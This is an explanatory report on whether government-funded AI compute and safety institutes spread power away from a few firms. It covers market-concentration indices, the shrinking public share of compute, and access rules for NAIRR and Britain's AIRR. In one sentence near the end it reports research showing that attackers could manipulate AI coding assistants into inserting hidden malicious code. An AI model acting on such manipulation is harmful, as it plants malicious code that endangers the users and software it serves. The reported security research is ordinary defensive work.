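# Does public funding of AI compute and safety research reduce concentration of power?

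## What does concentrated power over AI mean, and how could public money reduce it?

Power over artificial intelligence is concentrated when a few actors control the resources behind AI systems, or the decisions about those systems that affect many other people. Most of these actors are companies. A handful of them own most of the computing power behind the strongest models and decide who may use, test and study those models. Governments now pay for supercomputers, research grants, publicly built models and institutes that test commercial ones, partly in the hope of spreading power more widely.

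*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes power centralisation among the risks of AI. It defines this as power and resources concentrating among those who own or have access to powerful systems, leading to unequal benefits. However, Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that benefits may spread widely while decisions and profits stay with a few firms. For example, millions of people can have a cheap chatbot without having any say in how it works.

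### How developers build and share models

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model, which means giving it an input and computing an output. Training and running a model both need compute, or processing power, which mostly comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training is the most demanding part of development, but a popular model also needs a lot of compute afterwards because many copies run at once.

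*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI and explains why governments so often act on compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so a government can count them, block their sale, or buy some and give out time on them. Public compute is any scheme that uses government funds to give chosen groups access to compute, whether or not the state owns the machines. Examples include the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and the European Union's AI Factories.

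A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt or build products on. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, trace the name to the expectation that such models will be used in many settings. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time, so today's frontier model may not be one next year.

Developers share models to different degrees. With hosted access, people use a model over the internet while the provider keeps the weights and can set terms or end the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights, even if the developer withholds the data and training code. "Open source" is a stricter label, since the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data. Controlled release means giving a model, or its riskier abilities, only to approved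 users, in stages or with safeguards. These restrictions do not always hold. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case, and a week later someone leaked them to the public, according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023).

### Economic, epistemic and political power

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power in society into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. A simpler division into economic, epistemic and political power is enough for judging public spending on AI.

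Economic power shows up in market shares, prices and control over inputs that rivals cannot do without. A firm that controls such an input can refuse to supply its rivals, which economists call foreclosure.

Epistemic power is power over what other people can find out, which depends on who can study the models and who sets the research agenda. Marciniak describes a research divide in which groups without industrial-scale compute can work on small models and efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems. Secrecy widens this divide. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect changes in method, because the team revised the indicators and assessed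 a different set of companies, but part of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Political power is the ability to decide for others when a model is released, which uses are acceptable and what the law requires. States hold some of this power, and companies hold some through what Marciniak calls private governance. A provider's terms of service can prohibit certain research or let the provider suspend an account, and users have little room to negotiate. Marciniak sees the greatest danger when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists. Economic power can also become political power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws on economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means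 and motive to seek political influence, which then protects its market position.

Economic power over open AI models can spread out even as knowledge of what went into them becomes more concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads between 2020 and 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and individuals, online communities and Chinese companies had taken their place. Over the same years, the share of downloads going to models with open training data fell from 79.3% to 39%. Someone who downloads one of the newer models can usually run and adapt it, but often cannot check what data it was trained on.

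The economic half of that example calls for caution because downloads are only a rough proxy for use, and concentration began to rise again in 2025 as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen gained ground. Longpre and colleagues also cite an estimate that closed models take 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, which would mean that the earlier fall in concentration happened in a small part of the market.

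### Measuring market concentration

The usual measure of economic concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the percentage share of one firm, s₂ that of another, and so on for all n firms. Squaring makes large firms count for more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, which yields 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,600 corresponds to slightly fewer than four. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and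 highly concentrated above that. The second Trump administration kept those guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post.

Akimitsu applies the index to each layer of the AI supply chain, with figures as of July 2026:

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
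| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

On these numbers, models are the least concentrated layer, although they attract most of the public debate, and the severe bottlenecks are in chipmaking. But the figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, so it leaves out people who use a company's own chatbot. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter for their own study and judged its users and selection of models too limited. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much higher HHIs for sales of language-model services, 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over that period. Du calls the market moderately concentrated at the later value, using an older threshold of 2,500, but it is still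 highly concentrated under the current, lower threshold.

The HHI also depends heavily on what one counts. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the organisation that produced them, the HHI stays near 500. When the same models are grouped by country, it is about 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026 (a provisional figure for part of the year), because nearly all of them come from the United States and China. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates the HHI from the number of business relationships each company has, and warns that shares of revenue would probably show more concentration. Marciniak notes that several competing models may all run in the same company's data centres, and a low HHI for models would not reveal their shared dependence on that company.

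### What "democratising AI" can mean

Companies and governments often describe wider access as democratisation. Seger and colleagues found people using the phrase for four different aims, which sometimes conflict.

Democratising use means making AI tools easy and cheap for many people to use. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build AI. For example, the French government funded BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and more than 1,000 volunteers contributed. Democratising profits, as Seger and colleagues call it, means sharing out the money AI makes. Later summaries such as *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) refer to benefits instead of profits. Possible methods include taxation and a "windfall clause", under which a firm promises in advance to donate part of any enormous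 profits. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects some influence over decisions about its use, development and release, through legislation, public hearings or citizens' assemblies.

Democratic governance can conflict with democratic use when a tool is dangerous. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using an AI system that discovers drugs, and someone could use the same system to design poisons. A public that understood this might vote to restrict the system, in which case democratic governance would reduce democratic use. Public compute raises the same difficulty, since processing power that helps a small laboratory can also help a malicious group build or modify a large model. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues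 (2024) go further in *Democratic AI is Possible*, arguing that effective democratisation requires democratic governance of AI.

This standard is hard to meet, and Seger and colleagues acknowledge that the available methods have weaknesses. Volunteers in a consultation do not represent the public, and national legislatures have no authority beyond their borders. They see more promise in assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. Still, whether a publicly funded supercomputer counts as a success depends on what democratisation means. If it means access, it is enough that more people use the machine, but if it means governance, the public must also have some influence over what the machine is for.

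### Four routes from public money to dispersed power

**Rival capacity.** With enough public compute, a university or start-up could train models that compete with those of the dominant firms. This may cost less than those firms' spending suggests. Du estimates that DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.4 million to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million, and attributes the gap to a more efficient design. Good evidence for this route would be models that depended on public machines for their training and then won customers from the dominant firms. Falling prices alone would be weak evidence. The cheapest capable models cost about 600 times less per unit of text in 2025 than GPT-3 did in 2020, but Du credits better software and price competition between companies, with no role for public programmes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also notes that a country that runs someone else's model cheaply has not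 gained the ability to train its own, and that the infrastructure for advanced training keeps becoming more concentrated. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, doubts that they can compete effectively in fields where a few commercial providers already dominate, such as programming and translation.

**Independent knowledge.** Public money can pay researchers to examine AI systems without relying on the companies that sell them. This route works through epistemic power, so a programme could succeed without changing any company's market share. Signs of success would include research questions that no company chose, and published findings that companies had not volunteered or would have preferred to keep quiet. Researchers needing a company's permission to begin or publish their work would be evidence against the route. Access to compute also doesn't give researchers everything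 they need. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. A grant of computing time reveals none of this about another organisation's model.

**Public alternatives.** A government can fund models and services that stay under public control, so that a hospital or school does not have to accept a commercial provider's terms. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, calls for open components, public-interest purposes and democratic control, and argues that the goal should be to reduce dependence rather than match commercial systems. Market share therefore matters less here than it does for rival capacity, because even a rarely used public model could be valuable if public services could switch to it when a supplier raised prices or withdrew. *Buy versus Build an LLM* identifies the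 best opportunities as those where commercial incentives are weak or where trust and local needs are especially important. A model that nobody adopts, or that stops working when a commercial cloud company ends its contract, would be evidence against this route, although *Public AI* accepts that some dependence on chipmakers and cloud providers is unavoidable.

**Informed rule-making.** Officials who understand the technology can write better rules and don't have to take a company's word for what its models do. Sastry and colleagues call this visibility, the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. Safety institutes are government-funded bodies that test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, then became CAISI, and was renamed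 CAISSI in 2026. Both may examine a model before its public release (pre-deployment testing). The state gains little power from this knowledge if companies can ignore the findings without consequence. The strongest evidence for this route would be a release that a company delayed, a safeguard that it added or a rule that a legislature passed because of what public testers found.

The effect of each route is the difference between what happens with the public money and what would have happened without it. Du's index more than halved in three years, and a government that had opened a supercomputer during that time could easily have claimed credit for the drop, even if the supercomputer had not contributed to it.

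### Value capture and a shift of power to the state

Value capture occurs when the benefits of a public programme go to firms that were already dominant. Some of it is hard to avoid. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips inside most AI data centres, so a government that buys compute will usually be that firm's customer. Such a purchase is not necessarily a failure, since a university may buy from a dominant chipmaker and still become less dependent on the companies that build the models. It is worse if researchers cannot move their work off one company's cloud, or if publicly funded results become a dominant firm's private property. Marciniak adds a less visible form, in which free cloud credits steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform. *Public AI* proposes attaching conditions to public compute, so that those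 who benefit also accept duties of openness and public purpose.

Public funding could also fail by moving power from companies to the state. Sastry and colleagues, who favour a larger role for governments in steering compute, list centralisation of power among the risks of that role and ask for procedural safeguards. The danger grows when one government owns the machines, picks their users, tests private models and writes the rules. Access that depends on political favour, or test results that only officials see, would be evidence of this failure, while published criteria, independent allocation of machine time and a right of appeal would be evidence against it. Marciniak's conditions for harmful private governance apply equally well to a public agency. Public ownership of the machine does not much help researchers who have nowhere else to go, cannot learn why the agency turned them down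 and cannot appeal.

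## How large is public compute beside private compute?

Public compute is a small and shrinking share of the world's AI compute, although governments keep buying larger machines. The biggest public systems still have enough chips for a training run as large as those behind most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Such a run needs a fixed amount of computation, so public systems can be large enough for it even as growth in the world's total compute shrinks the public share, on which concentration depends.

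### The shift to private ownership

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tracked who owned AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it contained chips suited to AI training, was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. They found candidates through automated web searches and existing lists, then checked each one by hand. After they removed planned, duplicate and doubtful entries, 470 systems remained for the ownership analysis. They classed a system as public if a government or university owned it, private if a company did, and mixed if ownership was shared or a government had paid more than a quarter of the cost of a private project.

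In 2019 companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in the dataset, and public bodies owned about 60%. By 2025 companies owned about 80% and public bodies about 15%.

Over those years, the performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, a public machine that began level with a private one would have about an eighth of its performance after six years. The world's leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine that cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which the company xAI had built with 200,000 chips for an estimated $7 billion. The largest public machine at that time, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

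El Capitan cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus, so the government seems to have got more performance per dollar. Discounts may be part of the reason. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that American national laboratories have paid far less per chip than industrial buyers. But their own cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, so the size of the government's advantage is unclear.

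The dataset's larger weakness is its coverage, which is only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and varies by company. It includes about 43% of the capacity at Meta, 10% at Amazon's cloud division and none at Apple. Pilz and colleagues still consider the shift to private ownership robust, because it is large and appears across the whole dataset. The exact shares are less certain. Governments tend to publicise their machines and companies often keep theirs quiet, so the true public share in 2025 was probably below 15%. In the extreme case, where the dataset includes every public machine, public bodies would have owned only 1.5–3% of the world's capacity.

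Researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than an academic group can afford. They also cite a finding that universities' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

### Newer ownership figures

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, thanks to chips it designed itself.

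Companies do not publish full inventories, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI estimated the hyperscalers' purchases from the chipmaker Nvidia by combining Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the buyers' own spending figures. It then converted different chips into a common unit, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The conversion uses each chip's maximum speed, so it does not account for differences in real performance.

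Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives no separate share for governments. A significant minority of the world's chips belongs to owners grouped as "other", and the figure for China covers companies based there without showing what the Chinese state owns. Nobody can therefore use these data to update the 15% figure. They do show that the largest private owners increased their share while several governments were opening new machines.

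Owning chips is also different from developing frontier models with them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of their chips for advertising, search and recommendations. Epoch AI concludes that the top frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow much within a few years. A public laboratory could also rent chips, which would give it capacity without changing who owns them.

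*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or roughly 27% of all deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100s, against which public systems can be compared. The total is approximate because some of the sites were still under construction.

The world's total AI compute has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a public machine with 1% of the total on its opening day would have about 0.3% a year later and less than 0.1% after two years. To keep its share, a government would have to increase its compute at the same rate as the companies.

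### The main public systems

Public schemes range from finished supercomputers to plans without a budget. The amounts below are not strictly comparable, because some cover only construction and others include running costs or private contributions.

| Scheme | Date | Money | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, US Department of Energy | opened 2022 | about $600 million | about 38,000 |
| El Capitan, US Department of Energy | opened 2024 | about $600 million | about 44,000 |
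| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, US | began January 2024 | a federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version | uses existing and donated machines |
| State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, US | announced August 2026 | $100 million | depends on the hubs chosen |
| Isambard-AI, part of Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) | fully opened July 2025 | £225 million | 5,448 |
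| JUPITER, Germany and the EU's supercomputing body EuroHPC | opened September 2025 | about €500 million, including running costs | about 24,000 |
| AI Factories, EuroHPC | 19 chosen by October 2025 | part of about €10 billion for supercomputing and AI, 2021–2027 | varies by site |
| AI gigafactories, EU | announced February 2025 | €20 billion planned, public and private | about 100,000 at each of up to five sites |
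| Empire AI, New York State | began 2024 | more than $400 million, public and private | fewer than 200 in its first machine |
| CalCompute, California | law signed September 2025 | none provided by the law | none; a plan is due by January 2027 |

Comparing chip counts can be misleading because one machine's chips may be several times faster than another's. Frontier has more chips than JUPITER, but Pilz and colleagues rate it at about 14,600 H100s. JUPITER's chips are each roughly as fast as an H100, so the machine has about 0.05% of the estimated world total.

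El Capitan, one of the largest public machines, mainly serves American nuclear weapons research, so most academics cannot use it. NAIRR and EuroHPC offer machines that are open to outside researchers, but they divide the time among many projects, so one team rarely has a whole system to itself.

The two American state schemes show that announced compute can be far from ready to use. New York's universities were using a small first system within a year of Empire AI's launch. California's law set up a group to plan CalCompute, but the legislature would have to fund its construction separately. The federal hubs are also at an early stage. The US National Science Foundation describes them as partnerships among state and local governments, universities, companies and charities, whose remit includes training as well as access to compute.

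Much more public capacity may be coming. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a 100,000-chip Nvidia system that it planned to build with Nvidia and Oracle. Projects like Solstice and the EU's gigafactories would be many times larger than Isambard-AI, but they rely heavily on private partners, so public money would not necessarily bring public ownership.

### Company spending

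The hyperscalers' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the year, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, the companies spend the equivalent of the NSF's entire hubs programme budget in a little over an hour.

GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a note from an investment firm, reports that Google raised its projected 2026 spending in July from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. The $15 billion increase was 150 times the hubs budget.

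These sums cover much more than AI chips. Capital spending includes land, buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Even at a site devoted to AI, much of the money goes on other things. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 could need $200 billion of hardware and $90 billion for the data centre around it. Many of the chips also run advertising systems or serve cloud customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. Still, if only a quarter of the $770 billion bought AI chips, that would be about 320 times the cost of El Capitan.

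### What a public owner would do to concentration

The HHI can show how much difference a new public owner would make. Imagine five firms that own 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of all AI compute. These shares are invented for the example. The HHI is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

Now suppose that a government adds its own machines and the firms keep all of theirs. Each firm's share shrinks because the total has grown. If the government owns a fraction *p* of the enlarged total, the new index is

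new HHI = (1 − *p*)² × 2,250 + (100*p*)².

If the government holds 1% of total compute, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of market concentration falls to about 2,206, a change too small to matter. If it holds 10%, the index falls to about 1,923, still above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

If the state instead pays the largest firm to build the extra 10% and lets the firm own it, that firm's share grows from 30 to 37%. The other four firms shrink to 22.5, 18, 13.5 and 9%, and the HHI rises to about 2,463. The same amount of new compute can therefore reduce or increase concentration, depending on who owns it. If the state kept full control over who used the machines, the higher HHI would exaggerate the firm's gain, because it counts only ownership.

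In this example, the HHI falls to a minimum of about 1,837 when the government owns roughly 18% of the total. Above that share, the HHI rises because the government is becoming one of the dominant owners. A single new owner therefore cannot bring this hypothetical market below the 1,800 threshold, but several public owners could if they made decisions independently.

A 10% share is far beyond current public plans. The world total is roughly 44 million H100s, so a government would have to add almost 5 million more to reach 10%, or about 200 machines the size of JUPITER. Five EU gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would hold about 1% of the total if every chip matched an H100. Newer chips are faster, which would raise that share, but the rest of the world will also have added a great deal of compute by the time the sites open.

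### What one training run needs

The comparison looks better for the public sector when the question is whether it could train a large model at all. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose that a run needs 10²⁶ operations and that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of the theoretical maximum. With 24,000 chips, roughly the number in JUPITER, the calculation is

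24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (9.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 10.4 million seconds, or about 120 days.

Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips, would need almost a year and a half. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the same speed would need about a month. These figures assume that one project has the entire machine and that nothing goes wrong. A less experienced team might achieve only 20% of the chips' maximum speed, which would double the time.

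A run of this size would have been enough to train many of Anthropic's recent models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that many used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

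So a government with a machine like JUPITER could carry out a training run on the scale of many frontier models if it turned other users away for four months. It could also rent chips for the run, which takes about 69 million chip-hours and would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

### Why one run does not make a rival

The final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's spending. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $140 million run would be less than 2% of that.

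Much of the rest goes on experiments. Before a final run, researchers test many designs, data mixtures and training methods, and most of these tests lead nowhere. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company supercomputers consistently had ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, before counting the compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why skilled staff cannot make up for a shortage of machines: without compute, researchers have no way to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

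progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this model, a public laboratory with as many researchers as a company but 1% of the company's compute for experiments would make progress about an eighth as fast. If it also had only a tenth of the researchers, its progress would be less than a twenty-fifth as fast. The model's exponents are rough assumptions, and a laboratory can save time by copying published results. Even so, a publicly funded AI model could match a commercial one at release and fall behind within months, because the company would be making progress faster.

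Serving users takes additional machines. A research supercomputer runs jobs from a queue, whereas a chatbot or coding assistant must answer at any hour and cope with sudden demand. Pilz and colleagues give this as one reason large technology companies build dozens of AI supercomputers while a government usually builds a few. The best hardware for serving users may also differ from the best hardware for training. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, yet it can run some trained models equally well because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore makes separate estimates of developers' compute for research, training and serving users. A government that budgets only for training could end up with a good model that few people can use.

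A public laboratory would also need data and staff, which a supercomputer budget usually doesn't cover. Companies have records of how customers use their products, and they rarely publish what is in their training data. They can also pay salaries that few public employers could match, and Pilz and colleagues describe research staff as a substantial and growing part of the cost of AI development.

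Knowing how to train a model well may be the hardest thing to buy. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and developers strengthen the behaviour that earns good scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives an example of how much reinforcement learning can contribute. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, but their scores on an index of general capability rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than the company's o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Some of these gains required extra compute, because reinforcement learning also uses chips. But a public team that could reproduce the pretraining without knowing the later methods would end up with a much weaker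 model.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If he is right, 10²⁶ operations were enough for Anthropic partly because of methods it has not published, and another laboratory might need considerably more for the same result. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing efficient, and McCandlish acknowledges that it cannot see its competitors' figures.

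Better algorithms can still help public laboratories by letting them do more with the same machine. Methods spread through publications, open-weight models and people who change jobs. If a new method cut the compute needed for training to a tenth, JUPITER could complete the example run in 12 days. But a company with a hundred times as many chips could use the same method and would keep its hundredfold advantage. Algorithmic progress therefore helps a public laboratory with a fixed goal, such as a reliable model for hospitals or schools, more than one trying to catch up with the leading companies.

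## Who uses public compute, and what do they gain?

Most grants of public compute are far too small to train a frontier model, though they can exceed what many academics have on campus. Grants of this size let more people study AI, so they are more likely to spread epistemic power than economic power. How much they spread it depends on who gets the compute and what those people could not have done without it.

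### NAIRR from pilot to permanent programme

In October 2023 President Biden gave the US National Science Foundation (NSF) 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* reports that it drew more than 150 proposals but could support only 35 in its first round. The selected projects ranged from studying the safety of language models to identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

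By April 2025, NAIRR had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). In September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects and more than 25 private and non-profit partners, which donate computing time, software and other resources.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF kept it going and in September announced an operations centre to make it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). They will operate a single national website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. At $7 million a year, the award pays for coordination and support and adds little compute. NAIRR also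 lacks permanent legal status. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish it, according to MeriTalk. Until Congress passes such a bill, a future administration could end the programme more easily.

### How an applicant gets machine time

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules as of January 2026. An applicant needs a project that involves AI and must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Universities and non-profits of any size qualify, and some companies may. Most of the machines are open to people of any nationality.

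The proposal is at most three pages long and explains the scientific goal, the compute the project needs, the technical help the team wants and the team's experience. The compute estimate is often weak. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives a good example, in which a team knew from earlier work that one training run took about 500 GPU hours. (A GPU is the usual type of AI chip, and a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.) The team planned 200 runs, divided them between two kinds of machine and asked for 50,000 GPU hours, plus 25,000 hours on a different type of chip. In a weaker example, the applicants asked for the equivalent of 72,000 GPU hours, citing experiments that had taken 2,000 hours or less, and didn't explain how they got from one figure to the other.

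At least two reviewers read each proposal, in a roughly monthly cycle. They judge its fit with NAIRR's priorities, the feasibility of the method, the team's experience and its need for the machines. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines, and may change the amount of computing time or move a project to another system. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on this committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners.

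Teams hear back within three months and, if approved, have a year to use their computing time. The first round allowed six months, according to NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Teams with awards must make their research products openly available and report on their progress, and NAIRR publishes information about each award. A team without test results to base an estimate on can apply for a start-up award, which offers up to three months on one system after a two-week review.

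These rules mostly favour independent research, because applicants choose their own questions within broad priorities and the openness rule stops a company from keeping the results to itself. Researchers have less independence in the "deep partnerships" route, where a company works closely with selected projects and the possible topics vary by company.

### British and European rules

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers computing time in fixed amounts. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, has awarded this time through the routes below, as described by UKRI and in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

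| Route | Open to | GPU hours per project | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | organisations including research institutes and health-service bodies | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |
| Open Access (closed July 2026) | researchers and AI developers from any sector, in priority fields | 50,000–1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months |

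The Gateway route is partly a way to qualify for the Innovator route. UKRI expects Innovator applicants to have already used a Gateway award, and it gives newcomers the full allocation only after they have spent a month showing that their work is feasible and can scale. According to StartupMag, they might do this by using at least 10,000 GPU hours. That is equivalent to running about 14 GPUs continuously for the month. Two experts review each Innovator application. The Innovator route had 2 million GPU hours, enough for 13 to 40 projects.

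AIRR does more for business than NAIRR does. Its Rapid Access route supports products that companies have not yet brought to market, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. But 20,000 GPU hours is only about nine chips running continuously for three months. A start-up could use that to adapt an existing model, but not to build a rival to a frontier model. The EU's AI Factories also have a commercial purpose, and EuroHPC, which runs them, has separate access routes for industry and science.

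### Who receives the time

Large universities did well in NAIRR's first round. Brookings attributes this to a short deadline and first-come, first-served awards, which suited institutions with staff who could prepare a proposal quickly. It suggests reserving some computing time for smaller institutions that apply later.

The best figures on institutions predate NAIRR. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at R1 universities, the American category with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared national machines between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. R1 universities also employ many of the researchers who need such machines, so these shares don't prove that the allocation was unfair. Spending on computing research also varies widely among R1 universities. The median was $6.1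 million in states that NSF classes as receiving little research funding, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

NSF often points out that NAIRR has reached all 50 states, but one project per state would achieve that. A better test would compare each type of institution's share of computing time with its share of eligible researchers.

Some obstacles to using public compute are unrelated to the number of chips. NAIRR's reviewers look for evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale before, which favours people who already had access to large machines. EDUCAUSE's *At the Intersection of AI and High-Performance Computing* (2025) reports that users also struggle with job scheduling, software and a lack of support from their own institutions. A university without technical staff may therefore gain little from an award, even if its researchers qualify for one.

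OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that graduate students made up most of the active users in the first year, and NSF counts 6,000 students over two years. Their training could spread expertise widely or supply the dominant companies with new employees.

Projects generally either study AI itself or apply it to other subjects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects. One trains a model to identify crop pests, and another helps to plan treatment for cervical cancer. A third tests how well AI systems can tie and untie knots in a simulated world. The other two bear more directly on safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and a project at Northeastern University lets researchers examine the internal workings of large language models.

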